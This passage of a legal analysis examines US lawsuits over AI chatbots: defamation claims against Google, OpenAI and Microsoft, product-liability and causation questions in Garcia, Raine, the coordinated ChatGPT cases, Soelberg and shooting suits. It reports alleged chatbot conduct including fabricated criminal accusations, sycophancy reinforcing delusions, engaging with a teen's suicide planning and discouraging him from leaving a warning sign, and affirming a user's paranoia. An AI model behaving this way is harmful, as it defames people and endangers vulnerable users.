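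Two of the pending cases suggest which errors source checks could prevent. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges that AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that none of the linked pages supported the claim. A source check might well have caught that error, but it would probably have missed the one in *Battle v. Microsoft*. Jeffery Battle, a veteran who teaches aviation, alleges that Microsoft's Bing merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name. Each half of the answer had an accurate source, but according to the Volokh Conspiracy, Bing joined the halves with "However, Battle was sentenced", so that they seemed to describe one man.

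Under Cason's approach in *Walters*, a plaintiff relying on Volokh's theory would need evidence, most likely from an expert, that such checks exist and work. Such evidence should be easier to get than it was in 2023, since many chatbots now search for sources and cite them. A plaintiff could point to a competitor's checks to show what was feasible.

### What changes after the company learns of the error?

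For most public figures, the best evidence will be that someone told the company the statement was false. Before anyone complains, the company knows only that its system makes mistakes. Afterward, its employees may know that a specific statement about someone is false, and if they let the system keep repeating it, a jury could find that they acted recklessly.

Starbuck posted about Bard's answers on December 13, 2023, tagging Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him that day, and in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation. Google's legal department received two notices from him, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 outputs in his suit came after those notices, between August 14 and October 17.

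Adams held that this was enough to proceed, even though neither side had shown her the notices. She reasoned that the notices might have identified the same statements and reached the people who could have acted. Delaware's test at that stage is whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, which is easier to meet than the "plausibility" test in federal court. Starbuck will eventually have to prove who at Google knew what. Google could also argue that its staff knew about some falsehoods but that the 22 outputs were new ones, since a model may produce a different falsehood each time someone asks.

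Keene has a clearer example of repetition. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says he complained several times and Google privately apologized for an "unknown error". On June 15, 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an Overview allegedly repeated the life-sentence claim. That statement should help him more than the later ones he cites, such as a description of him as a former drug "kingpin", because he has written a memoir about going to prison for drug dealing and a statement isn't libelous if its gist is true.

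A company can respond to a complaint, but the available methods are crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding when its answer would have included certain names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment. This kind of filter prevents the libel but also blocks accurate answers, including those about other people with the same name.

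A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes answers that linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme, and a similar answer that still appeared after the companies formally warned Google. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). The ruling has no force in the United States, where the First Amendment makes fault harder to prove.

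Starbuck also makes a stranger argument for actual malice. He alleges that Google's AI disclosed a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike, and that it gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly produced falsehoods about him. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery. Because a chatbot can make up a precise number as easily as a criminal conviction, the theory is unlikely to survive discovery unless Google's records support it.

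### How much damage can one reader do?

Under a doctrine called defamation per se, courts traditionally presumed that the most serious accusations, such as committing a crime, caused damage. The Supreme Court limited this doctrine in *Gertz*. If the statement concerns a public matter, the plaintiff must prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages. Without that proof, even a private person can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost money.

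The rule differs for private matters, and a chatbot's answer to a single user could easily count as one. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court upheld $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without proof of actual malice. A chatbot that gave the same false report to a single bank could cause just as much harm. An accusation of embezzling from an advocacy group is more likely to count as a public matter, as Cason held in *Walters*.

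Whether courts presume damage also depends on state law. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, doesn't presume it, and Google argued that Tennessee law governed the case. Adams found that his claim could proceed even under that law because he had alleged emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family. He had described death threats and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. She didn't require evidence that anyone thought less of him, though he alleged that two people had asked him about the accusations.

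### The private business and the public figure

Wolf River's case shows how much easier it is to sue as a private business with lost sales. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed canceled contracts, and former customers said they had backed out after seeing the false claim on Google. One customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. The company tried Google's correction tools without success, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, and sued in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses.

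That evidence addresses several of the problems that defeated the claim in Walters. The customers read the statement, believed it and acted on it, and Wolf River probably needs to prove only negligence. The amount of its losses is more doubtful. The company claimed $24.7 million in losses for 2024, equal to about 165 contracts of $150,000 each, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google will probably argue that customers cancel for many reasons.

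| Plaintiff | Defendant | Likely fault standard | Evidence of harm | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | OpenAI | Actual malice | None; the one reader didn't believe it | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Battle | Microsoft | Not decided | Alleged harm to his reputation and business | Sent to arbitration, 2024 |
| Wolf River | Google | Negligence | Canceled contracts | Back in Minnesota state court, January 2026 |
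| Starbuck | Meta | Actual malice | Not tested | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck | Google | Actual malice | Emotional distress; two people asked him about the claims | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Keene | Google | Actual malice | Alleged injury to his reputation | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

A public figure can still have bargaining power. Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely placed him at the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The suit ended with Meta hiring him to advise on political bias in its AI, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. He is seeking $15 million from Google.

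In 2024, for reasons unrelated to libel law, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland granted Microsoft's request to send Battle's suit to arbitration, a private process whose decisions set no precedent. Battle represented himself. Companies often put arbitration clauses in their terms of service, so someone with an account may have given up the right to a jury before the chatbot produced a false statement about them.

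## Is a chatbot a product, and when is it defective?

A chatbot may count as a product when the plaintiff blames its design, but probably not when the plaintiff blames only the ideas in its answers. A Florida federal judge made that distinction in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, and as of early December 2026 there was no reported appellate ruling on it. Whether a chatbot is a product matters most to users and families who say a chatbot contributed to a death or a breakdown.

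### Strict liability and negligence

In 1963 the California Supreme Court ruled for William Greenman, whose home power tool had thrown a piece of wood at his forehead. The court held the maker liable without proof of carelessness, so that manufacturers rather than the people they injure would bear the cost of defective products. Most states adopted some version of this rule. Negligence, the older theory, depends on the company's conduct.

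| | Strict product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must prove | The chatbot was defective and the defect caused the injury | The company owed a duty of care, broke it and caused the injury |
| Must the chatbot be a product? | Yes | No |
| What the company knew | Usually unnecessary for a design claim | Often decisive |
| Possible defendants | Commercial sellers, including some makers of components | Anyone who owed the plaintiff a duty |

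Plaintiffs plead both negligence and product liability because a company can defeat one claim and still lose on the other. In October 2023 a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, ruled that social media platforms were not products but let young users sue the companies for negligence. Conversely, if OpenAI persuades a jury that it tested ChatGPT as carefully as any reasonable company would have, it defeats the negligence claim, but the jury could still find the design defective.

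California also lets strict liability plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements as evidence of a defect. Courts usually exclude such evidence when a plaintiff offers it to show negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. The parental controls that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025 could therefore help to prove a defect in a California state court. Federal courts exclude such evidence in both negligence and strict liability cases, but may allow it for other purposes, such as showing that a change was feasible when the company denies it.

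### Product or service?

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American product law, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. It also counts things like electricity, which people buy and use in much the same way, but excludes services.

Courts have also excluded ideas from product law. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim over the mushroom encyclopedia, reasoning that product law covers a physical book but not the information in it. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished them by comparing a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use one. The judges also suggested in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

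Both comparisons fit a chatbot to some degree, since it is a technical tool whose output is mostly words. Older case law on software is unfavorable to plaintiffs. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. In one case, a man released before trial allegedly committed a murder, and the victim's mother sued the foundation behind a program that scores how risky it is to release a defendant. The Third Circuit held in 2020 that the program was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it offered information and recommendations. The program was also not sold commercially, so the case is a weaker precedent for a company with paying subscribers.

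Suits against social media companies have since changed how some judges approach the question. In March 2023, a California judge dismissed a design claim in *Jacobs v. Meta* because Facebook as a whole seemed more like a service. That November, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the youth addiction suits, examined each feature the plaintiffs blamed instead of classifying whole platforms. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) compares the two decisions. Gonzalez Rogers likened parental controls to the child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. It makes little sense to exempt a feature from product law because it is made of code if that law already covers its physical counterpart.

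Some judges postpone the question. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California trial judge held that alleging the Uber app is a product was enough for a strict liability claim to survive a demurrer (an early request to dismiss), and left the proof for later. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says courts are moving toward asking whether an alleged defect resembles the choices product law already covers, such as warnings, default settings and safeguards. It adds that a company may have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments even if it eventually wins the legal argument.

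In the California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. Law360 reports that OpenAI has also told the Florida federal court handling the Florida State University shooting suits that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one". OpenAI has a fair point that each answer is written for one user, much as a lawyer or doctor advises one client. But no professional at OpenAI exercises judgment over that answer. The company distributes the same system to hundreds of millions of people who cannot inspect it, and similar conditions led courts to adopt strict liability for factory goods.

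### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. According to his mother's complaint, he spent months talking with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, had sexual conversations with some of them, and came to feel he was in love with one. He withdrew from his family, quit the school basketball team and often slept too little. In February 2024, after trouble at school, his parents took away his phone. He found it several days later and told the character he would come home to her. The chatbot urged him to do so, and he died moments later.

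Garcia sued Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She claimed defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. She also claimed wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and a violation of Florida's consumer-protection statute.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of these claims proceed, but not the one for emotional distress. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service, but Conway treated it as a product for the claims about its design. She drew on a Florida case against Lyft, in which the plaintiff alleged that the company's app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. The Florida court had allowed that claim because it did not concern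 any idea in the app.

The Lyft analogy helps Garcia but is imperfect. A driver can crash while looking at any screen, whereas the characters' words to Setzer are central to how he was allegedly harmed. Conway traced the conversations to the alleged design defects, but a jury would still have had to separate the harm caused by the missing age check from the harm caused by the words, and no one has yet shown how to do that.

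On negligence, Conway found that the defendants had a duty of care because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that they could control. This finding does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product, so it could help plaintiffs in states that side with OpenAI on that question.

#### Google as a component maker

Garcia alleged that Google, which did not run Character.AI, had contributed the underlying technology and helped to build it into the app. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed chatbot technology at Google before they left to start Character.AI, and in 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired them both.

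A company that supplies a part can be liable if the part is defective, or if the company participates substantially in fitting a sound part into someone else's product and the combination is dangerous. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed against Google as a component maker, and also let her pursue the claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says the complaint sufficiently alleged both significant assistance and actual knowledge of the dangers.

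The component rule could affect any developer that licenses its model to other companies. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to thousands of app makers resembles a steel mill, which is not normally liable when a customer uses its steel to build a defective ladder. A developer is much more exposed to liability if its engineers help a customer tune the model into a romantic companion.

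#### The settlement

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the case settled in January 2026, before the trial planned for that November. Her earlier order is still the most influential US ruling on whether a chatbot is a product, even though she only assumed that Garcia's allegations were true.

### Two tests for a defective design

Even if a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff still has to show that it is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, usually in comparison with a safer version the company could have sold.

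Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the safer version (including whatever users lose), P is the reduction in the chance of injury, and L is the size of the injury. Suppose a safeguard would cost a chatbot company $2 million a year and prevent one death every two years on average. If the jury values a death at $10 million, the safeguard prevents $5 million of harm a year, more than it costs, so leaving it out is a defect. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody has reliable figures for P in the chatbot cases, but lawyers on both sides argue about these quantities.

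States choose between the tests or combine them. The Restatement requires the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design, but the Florida Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015 and kept the consumer expectations test. California allows either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff who shows that the design caused the injury can make the company prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could greatly help people suing an AI company, which holds nearly all the evidence about its own system.

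The consumer expectations test may be hard to apply to chatbots. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to products that ordinary people use enough to know how safe they should be. Everyone knows that a car should not explode at a red light, but people's expectations of a chatbot after six hours of conversation about death are much less clear, and a judge might decide that only experts can say how safe it should be. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, nevertheless rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI.

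### Four alleged defects

#### Flattery that reinforces delusions

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise its users. Developers can cause it by training a model on people's ratings of its answers, because people often prefer answers that please them. The plaintiffs in seven suits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025).

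In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model too eager to please, which is good evidence that a less flattering version was feasible. OpenAI can reply that it fixed the problem and that some warmth is useful to the great majority of users. Its better argument may be that flattery consists of words, which puts this claim close to the ideas that Conway excluded. The plaintiffs' best answer is that they object to training that rewards agreement on any subject, whether the user believes in a conspiracy or has a bad business plan.

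#### No break in conversations about self-harm

The Raine complaint suggests an alternative design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the allegation that OpenAI already had the means to stop dangerous conversations, and used them to block requests for copyrighted material but not to stop talk of self-harm.

That is strong evidence that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but weaker evidence that doing so would be safe. A request for song lyrics is fairly easy to recognize, whereas a question about suicide may come from a novelist, a nurse or someone in danger. Ending the conversation could leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. The complaint also suggests sending users to crisis services and flagging messages for human review. These measures avoid most of that problem, though human review means strangers read private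 conversations.

#### No age check

Among the alleged defects, the lack of an age check looks most like a defect in a traditional product. Websites that sell alcohol or offer gambling already use age checks. These checks mainly burden adults, who may have to show identification to a company they don't trust with it.

Even a perfect age check would have let Setzer use Character.AI under the company's own rules, because he signed up at 14 and it accepted American users from the age of 13. OpenAI also sets its minimum age at 13, with a parent's permission required until 18. The families therefore have to argue for a higher minimum age or a separate version for teenagers. An age check also would not have helped the adults who make up most of the early ChatGPT plaintiffs.

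#### Human-like personas

Plaintiffs also blame features that make a chatbot seem like a person. Lawyers for seven of the early ChatGPT plaintiffs list human mannerisms that suggest empathy, a memory that stores intimate details, pressure to continue the conversation and constant availability. They say these features together foster dependency and displace human relationships.

It is easy to imagine a less personal ChatGPT, since people would still use it to write emails and fix code. But customers come to Character.AI for the personas, and courts are reluctant to accept a different product as a safer version of the same one. Users also know that they are talking to software, which weakens the consumer-expectation argument, although a lonely 14-year-old may know this and still become attached.

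#### Must anyone explain the model?

National Law Review says it may be hard to identify the design choice that produced a harmful sentence if no programmer wrote it. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

I expect the difficulty of explaining how a model works to be a smaller obstacle to proving a defect than it sounds. An age check, a crisis referral and a memory setting are ordinary software around the model, and engineers know how they work. Even for sycophancy, an expert can run the same conversations through two versions of the model and count how often each one endorses a delusion. In California, a company's inability to explain its model may even hurt its defense, because *Barker* can leave the company with the burden of proof.

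### Failure to warn

A product with a reasonable design can still be defective if the seller does not warn of dangers that aren't obvious. In California, even a strict liability claim for failure to warn covers only risks the company knew of or could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, so it is closer to negligence than a design claim is.

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI never warned users or parents about the risks of dependency, delusions or suicidal thinking. OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes covers only accuracy. A proper warning would have cost little, and requiring one would not change the chatbot's answers. But a teenager may ignore a warning, so failure to warn parents is probably the stronger claim. A warning also doesn't excuse a danger that the company could reasonably have designed out.

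A failure-to-warn claim may be less likely to survive than an ordinary negligence claim if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), Judge Kuhl sustained a demurrer to the plaintiffs' "Non-Product Negligent Failure to Warn" claim, though she allowed them to amend it.

### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

The question *Garcia* left open is now before the San Francisco Superior Court in the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). California can assign related suits from different counties to one judge, who manages the evidence and decides common legal questions. The plaintiffs keep their own cases, unlike members of a class action.

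San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, brought together twelve suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties. The attached petition, written by plaintiffs' lawyers, describes the first eight. Five were brought by relatives of people who died, aged 16 to 48. In the other three, adults say that ChatGPT caused delusional disorders. All eight involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a killing.

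All eight suits claim strict liability and negligence, each for design defect and failure to warn, along with unfair business practices. Those over a death add wrongful death. Four also rely on a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, under a doctrine that treats breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence. The lawyers estimated that preparing the eight cases would take testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, which no single family could easily pay for.

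The proceeding has grown quickly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that on August 4 Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees it, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. Microsoft is also a defendant. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family says that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The San Francisco Focal's local news report *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number of coordinated suits at 33 as of December 1 and describes whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question. No ruling on that question had been reported by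 early December.

Schulman's answer will apply directly only to the coordinated cases. However, the February order names the First Appellate District as the reviewing court, and a published decision from that court would bind trial courts throughout California. The first appellate ruling is therefore most likely to come from JCCP 5431.

A federal judge could decide whether a chatbot is a product, and when it is defective, before a California appeals court does. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg, who decided the Meta advertising cases, refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had pointed to the overlap with the state litigation, but Seeborg thought differences in the alleged harms could lead to different outcomes. If he reaches the question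 first, he will have to predict how the California Supreme Court would rule.

Cases like that one also depend on how product law treats bystanders. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to people hurt by someone else's defective car. Someone attacked by a deluded user could make a similar argument, but the user's own decision to attack makes it harder to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

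### Harm that product law leaves out

Product liability law compensates mainly for death, bodily injury and damage to property. A user who becomes dependent on a chatbot, loses a marriage and is miserable for a year may have no strict liability claim unless the distress comes with a physical injury. The 2024 study's two stories about Riley differ in roughly this way, since only the first involves self-harm.

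Paul Hebert's suit will test how strictly courts apply this limit. Tech Observer reports that Hebert, who founded a support organization called the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm during several months of 2025. He also alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide. He filed the case as related to JCCP 5431. The plaintiffs who describe psychosis have a somewhat stronger position, since a diagnosis and a hospital stay look more like an injury than distress alone. New European Union rules, due to apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and cover medically recognized psychological damage. Some US bills would also define AI systems as products.

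Product law usually doesn't cover money lost through bad advice either. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general suing OpenAI complain about poor tax advice, among other things. A private user who paid a penalty after following such advice would normally need a contract, negligence or consumer-protection claim, because strict product liability doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Strict liability also doesn't cover some deployers. A clinic that uses a chatbot while treating patients is providing a service and generally isn't a seller of the chatbot, so a patient would have to either prove the clinic was negligent or sue the developer.

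## How can anyone prove that a chatbot caused a death or injury?

The best evidence is usually the conversation, because the company's records show what the chatbot wrote and when, though not why the user acted as they did. As of early December 2026, there was no reported US verdict on whether a chatbot had caused a death or an injury. The closest guides are older cases about suicide and crime, a few early rulings, and a Los Angeles jury's March 2026 verdict against two social media companies.

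### Factual cause and proximate cause

Under the "but for" test of factual cause, a company's wrongdoing caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The wrongdoing is a defect in the chatbot or the company's carelessness. A family suing over their son's death therefore has to show that he would be alive if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT properly, not just that he would be alive if ChatGPT didn't exist.

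This test leads to absurd results when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two people separately set fires that merge and burn down a house, each can say that it would have burned anyway. Courts developed the "substantial factor" test for such cases, and California now uses it for nearly all injuries. Under the state's standard jury instruction, conduct is a substantial factor if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way, even if it wasn't the only cause. But judges usually add that conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, so the test is less generous to plaintiffs than it sounds.

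Suppose that interrupting conversations about suicide would save three of every ten people who otherwise die. If a company never interrupts them and ten users die, it could have saved three. But if the families have only that statistic, all ten will lose their lawsuits, because each relative had a 70% chance of dying anyway. To win, a family needs evidence that their relative was one of the three.

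Proximate cause limits liability to harm that is direct and foreseeable enough. The company must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, though not necessarily the exact events. Most disputes are about what someone else did afterward. If a later act is independent and unexpected enough, courts call it a superseding cause, and the original wrongdoer is not liable. Because a chatbot mostly produces words, a human decision nearly always comes between its output and the injury.

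### A user's suicide: *Raine v. OpenAI*

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the causal chain. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court allowed an exception where negligence had left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. The court was more willing to hold someone liable if they had meant to cause serious distress. Hospitals and jails can also be liable because they have a duty to protect the people in their care. Counselors without medical training may not have that duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court ruled for pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man without sending him to a professional.

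Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, that he was confiding in it about his anxiety by late fall, and that it was discussing methods of suicide with him by January. According to the complaint, he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, and the conversations continued. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT replied that this did not mean he owed them survival, and it offered to draft a note. Hours before he died, it allegedly answered technical questions about his preparations.

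Another exchange may matter most for causation. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. If jurors believe that he would have left it out and that a parent would have seen it, the Raines can argue that a different reply might have prevented his death. Adam's message also suggests that he had not made up his mind, which makes it harder to describe his death as an independent choice.

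The Raines also blame changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to continue them. In February 2025 it allegedly took the subject off its list of disallowed content and asked for extra care instead. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. The timing fits his parents' theory but is weak evidence, since a teenager in deepening despair might have written more anyway. A new edition of the Model Spec also doesn't show when, or whether, the model Adam used changed, because it describes only intended behavior.

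In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Carrier Management, 2025). It said that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He had also written that people he reached out to ignored him. According to *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide*, the company also said he had blamed a higher dose of a medication for worsening his depression. It accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and gave the court the transcripts under seal.

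His earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's strongest evidence on factual cause, because they support the argument that he might have died even without ChatGPT. They help OpenAI less on other points, since a defendant who makes a vulnerable person worse is still liable even if a less vulnerable person would not have been harmed. The 100 referrals support both sides, because they show that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him, but also that it produced 100 warnings about the danger and still continued the conversation.

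OpenAI also blamed Adam for breaking its rules. Its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer. Gizmodo adds that he lacked the parental permission that users under 18 need and that OpenAI accused him of bypassing its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." OpenAI's argument is weak on proximate cause, since a company that forbids a use has foreseen it, but it could still reduce the damages. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, even in strict liability cases, though they judge a 16-year-old's conduct against that of other 16-year-olds.

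*Raine* is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge combined the cases early in 2026 and paused them until a trial judge took over. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more, and Swift (2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. By early December, no trial date for *Raine* or ruling on what caused Adam's death had been reported.

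The nearest ruling is still Judge Conway's in Megan Garcia's case. She let the wrongful death claim and others proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025), so she did not treat Sewell Setzer's suicide as an automatic bar to the claim. The case settled before a jury decided what caused the suicide.

### A crime by someone else

A person attacked by a chatbot user must also show that the company owed them a duty of care. People generally have no duty to stop a stranger's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates a duty to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

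A plaintiff doesn't need that exception if the company helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced a car off the freeway and killed its driver. The same court held the station liable because it had encouraged the race and could foresee the result. OpenAI describes the chatbot cases as failures to warn, like *Tarasoff*, while the victims argue they are more like *Weirum*.

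#### The Soelberg murder-suicide

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking with GPT-4o. The executor of Adams's estate, First County Bank, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in California state court. The bank's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls it the first wrongful death case to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Soelberg's estate filed *Lyons v. OpenAI* in federal court in December 2025. Both suits allege that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that his mother and others were plotting against him.

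Judge Seeborg's order of April 13, 2026, decided only whether the two cases could run in parallel, but it is relevant to causation. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions and violence in a way that caused Adams's death and whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide may be separate questions. He added that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other. Proving that ChatGPT deepened a user's delusions therefore does not by itself prove that it caused a killing. Hagens Berman, which represents Soelberg's estate, lists the order as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but Seeborg did not rule on whether the allegations make a valid claim.

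Psychosis could help these plaintiffs prove proximate cause. If ChatGPT pushed Soelberg into a state where he couldn't control what he did, his acts look less like the free choices that break a causal chain. Factual cause is harder to prove because he may already have been ill. His estate concedes in its complaint that he was "more than ready to believe" the delusions.

#### The Florida State University shooting

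A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the resulting suits. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Gourley also named more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

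OpenAI's defense that it supplied only public facts concerns causation as well as free speech. If the gunman could have found the same answers with a search engine, he might have carried out the same attack without ChatGPT. The plaintiffs need to show that the chatbot added something, such as encouragement or help in turning scattered facts into a plan. A newer suit, over a plot in North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

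OpenAI also contends that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman intended. Florida law may help the victims more than *Tarasoff* would. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. But a court would have to accept that releasing ChatGPT created a foreseeable risk of shootings, which are harder to foresee from general use than harm to a lonely teenager. No ruling on these motions had been reported by early December.

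#### Tumbler Ridge

The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise the question of duty more sharply because OpenAI had banned one of the shooter's accounts months before the attack without telling the police. The shooter killed eight people in February 2026. Victims filed 30 new suits in September, according to The Guardian (2026).

OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the litigation in December. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's argument that it lacks a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As with Adam Raine's referrals, those figures suggest that ChatGPT resisted, but they also make it harder to say that nothing alerted the company. OpenAI has a stronger argument about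 the consequences of a general duty to warn. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't assess each one as a therapist assesses a patient, so it would send the police many false alarms about people writing fiction or venting anger.

### What evidence could prove causation?

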